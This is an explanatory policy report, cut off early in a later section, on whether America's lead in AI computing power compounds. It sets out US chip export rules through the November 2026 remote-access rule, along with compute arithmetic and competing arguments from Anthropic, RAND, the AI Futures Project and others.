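# Does a lead in AI computing power compound, and what follows for chip exports?

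## What a compute lead is, and what the export rules restrict

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. The United States has several times as much compute as China. Since October 2022, the US government has restricted sales of the best AI chips to Chinese firms to keep an advantage. Yet American models lead Chinese ones by only about six months, according to researchers' estimates in a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in late 2026.

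People draw very different conclusions from those two facts. Some expect the hardware lead to compound until China cannot catch up, in which case every advanced chip sold to a Chinese firm would hurt the American position. Others expect copying, diminishing returns and Chinese chipmaking to erode the lead. Others argue that selling chips keeps rivals dependent on American technology, and still others that AI will change economic growth so much that today's chip counts will stop mattering. Some participants have money at stake. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia sells chips.

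### What the chips do

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training finds good values for them. The training program feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction with the words that actually follow, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all the work is multiplication and addition, and an AI chip can do a huge number of these operations at once.

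A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An Nvidia H100, the industry's standard AI chip in 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ a second in practice, so 10,000 of them would take roughly 17 days. The chips must exchange results throughout the run, so developers of frontier models (the most capable at a given time) want large clusters with fast connections.

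Training has two stages. Pre-training builds a model's basic abilities and takes very large runs, while post-training refines how it handles particular tasks. Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps a follower most directly in post-training. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who told the broadcaster VOA in a written response that losing access to chips hurts pre-training, while losing access to a rival's outputs hurts post-training sooner.

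Developers also need chips for research. Before a big training run, they train many smaller models to compare designs, data and training methods. Most of the ideas fail, and a failed experiment uses as much chip time as a successful one. Serving users, or inference, also requires chips. It takes about two operations per parameter for each token the model reads or writes. The model in the example above would have used as much compute on inference as on training once it had processed 30 trillion tokens.

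Serving customers, training models and running experiments all draw on the same stock of chips, and while a chip is doing one, it can't do the others. Serving brings in money now, training produces the next model, and experiments improve the models after that. A developer short of chips has to cut back, and it can choose to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments to protect its flagship model.

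That choice makes a national total a poor guide to who can build the best single model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compared compute to factory equipment. A firm with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products or sell them widely. As an invented example, suppose one country has 1,600 units of compute and another has 100. The first country's compute is split evenly among five competing developers, and each puts an eighth of its share, or 40 units, into its largest training run. The second country puts a fifth of its total, or 20 units, into one run. The first country's lead is 16 to 1 in total compute but only 2 to 1 in the largest training runs, though it still runs far more experiments and serves far more people.

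### Measuring a lead

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak arithmetic speed. US export rules use a closely related measure, total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The table uses the TPP figures in National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and the last column is each figure divided by 15,832.

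| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 1.0 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.3 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.4 |

The H100-equivalent is a convenient but somewhat crude unit, because it measures only peak arithmetic speed. The H200 counts as exactly one H100, although its memory moves data about 40 per cent faster, a real advantage in serving users, where chips are often idle until data arrives. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 per cent of the H100's arithmetic speed but faster memory, so counting in H100-equivalents makes H20s look much less useful for inference than they are. The unit also leaves out how well thousands of chips work together, an area in which RAND judged Nvidia's networking and software to be well ahead of the Chinese alternatives.

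A model's quality depends only partly on hardware. Algorithmic progress means better methods that achieve the same result with less compute. If a new technique trains a model to last year's standard with a third of the chips, each chip can do the work that previously took three. Effective compute is raw compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress. A country can therefore raise its effective compute without buying more chips, by inventing better methods or learning someone else's.

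A compute lead is a ratio, such as 16 to 1. A time lead is a number of months: how long before the follower matches what the leader can do today. Debates slide from one to the other, and the conversion depends on how fast everything is growing. Take the 16 to 1 lead again and let both sides' raw compute grow fourfold a year. The follower reaches the leader's present stock in two years, because 4 × 4 = 16. Now let methods improve as well, so that each chip does three times as much every year, and let both sides have those methods at once. Effective compute grows twelvefold a year, and the follower matches the leader's present level in about 13 months. In general:

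time lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

The same ratio gives a lead of fewer months when the field moves faster, although each of those months then contains more progress. The formula also assumes that the two sides use equally good methods and divide their chips in the same way, and neither assumption is exactly true. A follower with worse methods takes longer to catch up than the formula implies, while one that concentrates its chips on a flagship model catches up sooner. Diffusion, the spread of technology by trade, publication, hiring, copying or theft, also shortens the wait, since a follower does not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments.

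ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, uses another measure, "months of compute delay", in its analysis of the latest US rule. This is the extra time Chinese firms need to reach a given amount of compute because of the rule. If they would have reached that amount in March and now reach it in June, the delay is three months. The measure covers only hardware, and ChinaTalk expects the gap in what models can do to be narrower than the gap in compute, because followers can distil the leaders' models or steal from them.

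### Three claims about a lasting lead

"The lead will last" can mean several things, and the evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that the lead persists. If both countries triple their compute every year, a ratio of 10 to 1 stays at 10 to 1, and the follower stays the same number of years behind. The absolute gap also triples each year, from 9 units to 27 to 81, so on a chart the leader appears to be pulling away.

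A stronger claim is that the lead widens because one side spends more. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's threefold, a 10-to-1 lead becomes about 13 to 1 after one year and 18 to 1 after two. The cause might be deeper capital markets, more electricity, or a law that stops the follower from buying chips. The lead stops growing when that outside cause ends, for example when investors lose interest or the law changes.

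The strongest claim is that a lead compounds, meaning that being ahead makes a side advance faster, so the lead grows without further help. If two savers each earn 5 per cent compound interest, the richer one stays the same number of times richer. For that ratio to keep rising, the richer saver has to earn a higher rate *because* of being richer. In AI, the usual candidate for the source of that higher rate is automated AI research, in which AI systems design and improve AI systems. A country with more chips could run more of these artificial researchers, find better methods sooner, and raise its effective compute faster than its rival. Revenue is another candidate, if better models earn more money and the money buys more chips. Neither loop widens the lead if the follower obtains the same methods soon afterwards.

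One way to tell the last two claims apart is to imagine the leader without its head start and everything else unchanged. Spending explains the widening if the leader would still grow faster than its rival, and the head start explains it if the two would grow at the same pace.

Writers on the subject use "compound" more loosely than this. RAND argues in a commentary that America's compute advantage "compounds into a broader economic advantage over time", because more chips can run more AI workers across the economy. A compute advantage could produce an economic one in this way even if the ratio of American to Chinese compute never changed. For the lead to compound in the stricter sense, the extra output would have to help America add chips or improve methods faster than China can. RAND includes AI research among the jobs for those AI workers, which suggests such a feedback loop, but does not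 work out how strong it is.

An export rule that delays China by a year provides about a year's benefit if the compute lead merely persists. If the lead compounds, a year's delay at the right moment could have permanent effects, and even a temporary control that lets some chips through might be very valuable.

### Who makes the chips

No country makes advanced AI chips alone, and the restrictions work by pressing on a few companies.

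- Nvidia, in California, designs most of the chips behind the leading models, along with the networking and software that tie them together.
- TSMC, in Taiwan, is the foundry (a contract manufacturer) that makes Nvidia's chips.
- ASML, in the Netherlands, builds the scanners that print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers, and is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that the most advanced chips need.
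- Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, designs the Ascend chips, China's main alternative to Nvidia's.
- SMIC, China's largest foundry, manufactures chips for Huawei without access to extreme ultraviolet machines.

RAND estimated in 2025 that matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, along with more electricity and harder engineering, which illustrates the gap between the two chains.

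The US government can regulate a chip made in Taiwan because its rules cover foreign products that depend on American technology or software, and almost every advanced chip does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Most of them require the seller to apply to BIS for a licence rather than banning the sale outright. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS will probably refuse the application, while "case-by-case review" leaves the outcome open.

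### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

On 7 October 2022, BIS issued the first sweeping controls on exports to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The chip limits combined arithmetic performance with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia slightly modified its products to produce the A800 and H800, which it could still sell to China. RAND says those chips enabled the rise of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose models startled American observers in early 2025.

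A year later BIS closed that gap. The October 2023 rules replaced the test of data-exchange speed with one of performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. They extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries, to catch chips passing through third parties. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that the rules also restricted sales to overseas companies with headquarters in China, to stop Chinese firms from taking delivery abroad. Nvidia designed the H20 to fit under the new limits.

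In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide system of export controls. A group of close allies would have had almost unrestricted access to American chips, dozens of other countries would have faced national caps, and China and other countries under arms embargoes would have had no access. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) likened the system to wartime rationing. The rule also controlled the export of model weights, which are a model's trained parameters. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It did not replace the rule for 18 months.

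In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, which halted sales. In July the administration reversed course and promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 per cent of their revenue from such sales in China.

The next relaxation covered a much stronger chip, Nvidia's H200. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could ship it to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25 per cent of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. BIS set out the terms on 15 January 2026 in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from presumption of denial to case-by-case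 review. The H200 qualifies easily and AMD's MI325X qualifies narrowly, with a TPP of 20,919. Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, does not qualify.

Under the rule, shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number that customers in the United States have received. The seller must certify that the export will not delay any American order, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before they leave. The rule applied only to chips going from the United States to users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted the same H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial.

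Approvals between December 2025 and May 2026 covered nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, Reuters reported, citing licensing data that a House committee released in November 2026. The approvals allowed sales but don't show how many chips were sold. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Nvidia said during its November earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s.

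### The rule of November 2026

All these controls dealt with where a chip goes, but they were much less clear about who could use it once it was installed. A Chinese developer that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent time on them in a data centre in another country, which is called remote access. ChinaTalk estimates that such rentals supplied about a fifth of China's AI compute by November 2026, much of it from Malaysia.

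On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule against this practice, effective 19 November. A seller now needs a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. National Law Review calculates that this equals 758 H100s or 334 B200s. Frontier developers train on clusters of many thousands of chips, so the rule covers even modest rentals. It applies to customers whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. It also adds together data centres that share work over a network, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across several buildings.

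The seller has the first duty to investigate and must find out who its customer's customers are. If a data centre refuses to answer, or cannot, the rule presumes that the seller knew of the forbidden use. The rule also covers chips already abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an operator that switches existing machines to serving Chinese clients above the threshold needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original purchase.

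Operators that were already serving such clients have 90 days to obtain a licence. Lin reported that BIS guidance of 1 December gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. Accounts differ on the penalties for missing it. Mint lists fines, criminal charges and a place on the US trade blacklist, while Morrison Foerster quotes the rule's vaguer wording, that such operators will "face future export restrictions".

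The rule has other parts:

- It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever their use, because BIS considers the risk of smuggling from those countries high. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files monthly reports.
- It sets a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).
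- It makes it harder for foundries such as TSMC to treat advanced chips that Chinese firms have designed as exempt from control.
- It formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

The text leaves two gaps. It doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia. It also requires no licence for a data centre whose chips run only "commercial recommender systems", the software that ranks products or videos for users. This exemption excludes systems that generate new content, but some of the Chinese firms renting in Malaysia, including ByteDance and Alibaba, run large recommender systems and also build advanced AI models. The exemption's effect therefore depends on how BIS checks what the chips are used for.

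The legal basis for restricting remote access to chips is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that export law did not cover renting out computing power, because this is a service in which no chip or software changes hands. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have given it authority over such rentals, but Congress has not passed it. BIS now maintains that since 2023 its rules have forbidden sending chips abroad for a data centre whose main user is Chinese. An operator that relied on the earlier advice could cite it in its defence, and a court may have to settle the dispute.

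Congress may tighten the export rules through the annual defence act. On 3 December 2026 the last of the lawmakers whose consent was needed agreed to attach three export bills to it, Eastland reported. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to carry a means of tracking their location or monitoring inventory. The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and make those companies seek American permission before servicing restricted machines already in China. None of the bills was law by 4 December, but Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century.

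## The case that a compute lead feeds on itself and should not be sold

The strictest supporters of export controls expect the American lead in chips to compound. More chips should lead to better research and then to better models, which bring in money and speed up the next round of research. If they are right, America loses more than the work a chip can do when it sells that chip to a Chinese developer, because the buyer can use it to start the same process.

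The fullest statement of this position is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes two imagined futures. In one, the US government has shut off smuggling, foreign chip rentals and unauthorised distillation, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and gaining. In the other, it has left those routes open and Chinese models trail by only a few months. Anthropic thinks acting now may make it possible to "lock in" the longer lead.

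The range of 12 to 24 months is a judgement, but it can be roughly checked. Anthropic cites a study which estimated that tighter controls would leave America with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as in the earlier example, that ratio is worth just under 12 months, provided that Chinese developers copy nothing. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of 144 to 1. The bottom of Anthropic's range therefore requires tight controls and almost no copying. The top requires either much slower growth across the whole field or a process that makes American methods improve faster than Chinese ones, so the estimate depends heavily on the claim that the lead compounds.

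### From chips to better models and back

Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, calls the main loop the "compute–capability cycle". Egan's *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes developers using chips to run experiments that improve their next models, then using those models in their own research before anyone else has them.

There is good evidence that having more chips lets a lab run more experiments. The forecasting group AI Futures Project notes in its essay *Why America Wins* that OpenAI spent six times as much on compute as on staff. According to Anthropic, leading Chinese labs say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, adds that the shortage leaves researchers in these labs less free to try new ideas.

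Experiments also lead to better methods. By the estimate Egan uses, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. Anthropic describes algorithmic improvements as "both a function and a multiplier of compute", since finding them takes experiments and they then let every chip do more. But if both sides have a better method, the ratio between them stays the same. The lead grows only if the side with more chips finds methods sooner and keeps them to itself for a while.

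How much sooner? Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and that this makes its research something like 1.9 times as fast. The gain is smaller than the compute ratio because researchers can't run everything in parallel; some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If nothing leaked, an American lab working at that speed would cover nearly 23 months of its rival's progress every year, and its lead would grow by about 11 months a year. Nothing like that has happened. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, by an estimate from the research group Epoch AI in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

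The AI Futures Project acknowledges that methods leak between developers, who learn from each other's published papers, from talking to each other's models and from hiring each other's staff. The group thinks this explains why no big American or Chinese developer is more than about a year behind the leader. It also counts the leaks as a point in favour of chip controls, because if everyone soon has similar methods, the side with more chips wins. This argument gives good reason to think a compute lead will persist, but little reason to think it will compound, because the advantage in methods leaks away.

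The last link, in which better models speed up research, has been partly observed. Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's systems, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Proponents forecast that this help will favour whoever has the most chips, because they can run the most AI researchers and test the most ideas.

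The AI Futures Project modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplies the number of researchers by a thousand and each is as good as the best human. Research speeds up only 25 times, because the new researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The group concludes that compute is the scarce input, and that even two to four times as much human talent as America would make little difference for China. That conclusion about talent is premature. If smaller increases in talent followed the same pattern, four times the talent would make research about 1.9 times as fast, the same speedup Parrack expects from 3.5 times the compute. The argument for compute gets stronger as AI takes over the research, because human talent then matters less and more chips mean more AI researchers.

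Anthropic complains that Chinese labs use American models as tools in their own research. As long as they can, a better American model speeds up work in both countries, so this loop adds less to the American lead.

### Revenue, weapons, talent and allies

Supporters describe several other loops, and the evidence for them is more uneven.

One way a compute lead could feed on itself is through money. Better models earn more, and developers can spend the earnings on chips to make still better models. American developers have far larger revenues and financing, and the AI Futures Project estimated that Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It also estimated that compute in China cost around 60 per cent more than it would have without export controls. Yet Egan quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, as saying that the company's problem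 had never been money but the bans on advanced chips. If he is right, export controls are holding DeepSeek back, rather than the Americans' greater earnings, though money may well constrain other Chinese companies.

A lead in AI may also compound through other technologies. Anthropic expects advanced models to shorten research and development in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes "a widening lead across the full national security technology stack". If AI helps the leader design better chips, its lead in compute would grow too. Nearly every step of this argument is a forecast. The Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, which shows that armed forces can put new models to use but not how much a few months' advantage would be worth to them.

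Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the boldest answer in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The two armies were of similar size, but the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost tens of thousands, because coalition weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The comparison works only if AI makes it possible to invent, build and field decades' worth of new weapons in a few years. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that people who argue this way assert without showing that a better model leads to military dominance, and leave out manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances.

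The evidence that a compute lead helps retain talent is stronger. Qian cites figures showing that of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much and can't offer the same access to chips or the same exposure to frontier research. So the lead does help keep researchers in America, though high salaries and habit must explain some of the retention.

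Anthropic also expects a commanding lead to attract allies, who would buy American AI and help set rules for its use, strengthening the lead further. This too is a forecast, and Egan gives a reason to doubt it. She points out that controls broad enough to protect the lead can drive partners away, and that even close allies have begun to call for compute that does not depend on America. She would keep the largest clusters in the United States and among its closest allies, block China, and sell less powerful systems widely elsewhere. As a precedent, she cites Huawei, which sold telecoms equipment around the world before Western governments recognised the risks. Britain's BT expects to spend about $646 million over five years replacing that equipment. A country that builds its data centres around one supplier's chips will be similarly slow to switch, so Egan wants that supplier to be American.

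### The argument against selling chips

The loops matter for trade policy because they raise the price of a sale. Written out in full, the argument against exports has four premises:

1. An extra advanced chip adds to what Chinese developers can do.
2. Capability gained early multiplies, so a small gain now becomes a large one later.
3. A Chinese developer that cannot buy the chip will not get the same computing power from somewhere else.
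4. The years in which a lead matters most will come before China can make enough good chips for itself.

It follows that each sale gives China a lasting gain it could not otherwise have had in time, and that ordinary export revenue would not make up for the loss.

The first premise has support from an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, whom Anthropic quotes as calling the effect of supplying American chips "huge, really huge". How much an extra chip adds, though, depends on what its owner is short of. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated that by the end of 2025 America would have about three times as many AI chips as China, and better ones. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Harithas argues that comparing totals is a mistake, because China only needs enough chips in one place for one lab to match the best American models. It could probably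 already match the largest American training clusters of the time, which had about 100,000 chips. If so, a further shipment would do little for China's best single model, although it would still allow more experiments and serve more customers. Harithas does not expect China to keep matching American clusters, because by 2030 a single frontier model may need millions of chips.

The AI Futures Project reasons in the same way about the near future. It estimated that America had about 75 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China had 15 per cent. In its scenario, China gathers two thirds of its chips into one national project with 10 per cent of the world's compute, while the largest American project has 15 to 20 per cent. The national lead of five to one shrinks to at most two to one between the leading projects, and the group expects China to trail by only three to six months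 through 2028. Others go further and dispute the first premise. They argue that followers can stay close with far fewer chips, because copying and clever engineering can make up for much of the missing hardware.

The claim that a compute lead compounds depends on the second premise, which is also the subject of the disputes over leaking methods and automated research. Without that premise, a weaker form of the argument can still hold, in which denying a chip achieves only a delay and the government can weigh that delay against lost sales.

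Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, disputes the third premise, arguing that refusing sales to China builds up Chinese chipmakers instead. Anthropic replies with an analysis of Nvidia's and Huawei's plans, which projected that Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much total processing performance as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It adds that Beijing began its big investments in chipmaking years before the controls, so the controls can't have prompted them. This second argument answers only part of Huang's point, because a Chinese chipmaker can receive plenty of state money and still gain when its main competitor is kept out of China.

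Supporters of controls have not always been confident about this premise. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought that China could probably make adequate chips in large numbers within a few years, and that it might build power stations and data centres faster than America. He saw better algorithms as America's main advantage and feared that China would steal them. By 2026 Anthropic was describing chips as what Chinese labs lacked most. Smuggling also complicates the premise. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and each smuggled chip replaces one that the government refused to license.

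The fourth premise is that the most important years for AI will come before China can make frontier chips in quantity. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was several years from doing so and that the "critical period" for building very powerful AI would very likely fall within those years. The AI Futures Project put the crucial period in 2027 and 2028, before it expected China to make significant numbers of its own chips. It thought enforcing the controls could turn a slight lead that is almost gone by 2030 into a strong one that lasts to 2035 and beyond. It also accepted that China will be in a strong position if the period of very fast AI progress comes only in the 2030s. People who expect AI to transform the economy later, or over a longer period, attack this premise. In their view, the controls would have lost their effect before the important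 years began, and might have left China with a better chip industry by then.

### What the lead is meant to buy

A lead in AI is useful only for what its owner does with it, and supporters have some fairly specific uses in mind.

The clearest use of a lead is to reach dangerous abilities first and prepare defences. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities on its own and chain them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in the whole of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure before the vulnerabilities were fixed.

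This example doesn't depend on the lead compounding. A lead of a few months is worth having if defenders can find and repair the worst flaws in that time, and a longer lead lets them repair more. But the benefit depends on the leader sharing the model with defenders and on the defenders acting quickly. Holding a model back also uses up some of the lead. Amodei wrote on X in October that doing so with Mythos from February to June had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", in a passage quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

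A lead can also be used as bargaining power. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety and believes they will go best when America is far ahead, because Beijing will then have more reason to cooperate. Egan compares this to the United States using its influence in 2012 to have Iranian banks cut off from the SWIFT payment-messaging network, which many people credit with bringing Iran to the 2015 nuclear agreement. But Iran had no substitute for SWIFT, whereas China has its own AI developers and is building its own chips, so the same pressure might push it towards independence as easily as towards a deal.

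The benefit of a lead that Amodei has stressed most is time. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he explained that he could worry about a race and still favour export controls because, if the two countries are neck and neck at every stage, it will be rational for both to keep pushing ahead and nothing will restrain either. Aschenbrenner had already made the same point with numbers. He argued that a country two years ahead could use part of its lead, for instance to stop for six months at a critical moment and make sure its systems were safe. A two-month lead would be too short for that.

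### Slowing down by as much as the lead

Amodei's September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could catch up. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. The essay therefore asked for tighter limits on chips and chipmaking equipment, along with stronger protection against model theft and distillation (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

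Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, Freedom Bunker reports. That is shorter than the slowdown of a year or two that he wants. Anthropic hopes to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, which would be about long enough. Without a lead of that length, his rule would not allow the slowdown.

In November 2026 Amodei announced a small first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called this delay of at least six weeks very substantial. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw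 the original date or can check the new one, but grants that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing.

The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later, according to *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The effect can be this small because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff and AI models keep finding better methods in the meantime, and the postponed run can use them.

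Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help develop more capable ones, and Amodei asked Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. These waits act on the research loop itself, so they do more:

| Measure | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training postponed by six weeks | 2–3 days to dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
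| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months to fully automated AI research | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all office work | Lifland |

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model for the same purpose and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is limited because developers would keep using their previous best model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of results come from the same model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the results are about right, even the wait that Amodei wants Congress to impose would cause a delay shorter than the present American lead and far shorter than a year.

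Lifland draws a different conclusion from the numbers. He believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, and that no plausible lead over China is that long. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown with China, going on alone only if that failed. So the group would still prefer to avoid a race, even though it called enforcing chip controls the most important thing America could do to win one.

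Amodei's rule may also be too strict. It assumes that each month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. ChinaTalk argues that the lead often shrinks by less, because Chinese labs make much of their progress by following American ones. Suppose that following puts Chinese labs six months ahead of where they would otherwise be. If American labs delay each public release by an extra six months, Chinese labs lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the gap may hardly change. The argument is strongest for delayed releases. Limits on research itself would shorten the lead, though ChinaTalk does not expect them to eliminate it.

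Parrack reaches a similar conclusion by considering hardware. With about nine times China's compute, American labs could match the speed of Chinese research using a fraction of their chips and use the rest for safety and security. This would work only if they stopped China from stealing the results, because a stolen model would immediately erase most of the lead. If either argument is sound, a compute lead can allow a longer slowdown than its length in months would suggest.

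### How far ahead is far enough?

On a trip to Washington, Qian heard several people say that stricter export controls would put America further ahead and so make it more comfortable with slowing down. Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Amodei's essay calls for keeping the lead "as large as possible", which doesn't set a point at which to start slowing down.

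Qian thinks the missing number is more a psychological problem than a technical one. Evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, yet Americans still describe China as catching up or about to win. When the benchmarks look reassuring, they worry about China's engineers, electricity or data instead. Qian argues that these matter less than people suppose. China generates about twice as much electricity as America, for example, but electricity can't replace advanced chips and memory. As long as Americans keep moving from one supposed Chinese advantage to the next, they can always use "get ahead first" as an argument against regulating the pace of AI.

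Much of Qian's evidence supports Anthropic's case, since both treat chips as the binding constraint. They disagree about what to do with the lead. Anthropic does name a lead of 12 to 24 months, but as something to lock in and then expand, and it does not commit anyone to slowing down on reaching it. Believing that a lead compounds makes it harder to choose a stopping point. If each month of lead produces more lead, there is always a reason to wait a little longer before using any of it to slow down.

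The belief that a lead compounds can make the race worse, whether or not it is true. A government will not take great risks to gain a month's lead if it thinks the lead is worth only a month, but it may take very large risks if it thinks the lead could become permanent, and so may its rival. In 2024 Aschenbrenner expected any arms-control agreement to be unstable in a tight race, because both sides would believe that falling months behind "could mean being permanently left behind", and each would fear that the other was about to break out. His remedy was a large American lead. That gives America room to be careful, but it leaves China with all of its reasons to hurry, and perhaps with a reason to interfere with American projects while it still can. Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Neither Amodei's argument about neck-and-neck racing nor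 Aschenbrenner's about a healthy lead covers how the country that is behind would respond.

Anthropic warns that calling the competition a "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. But in the same paper it calls 2026 a "breakaway opportunity" and says the chance to secure the lead may come only once in a generation. President Trump put the idea more simply when he rejected calls for a slowdown in September, saying that the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins". *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) refers to these remarks.

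## The case that followers with less compute stay close

A large lead in chips may produce only a small lead in AI. Each increase in compute improves a model by less than the one before, and a follower can learn much of what the leader has discovered without repeating the leader's experiments.

### Diminishing returns to compute

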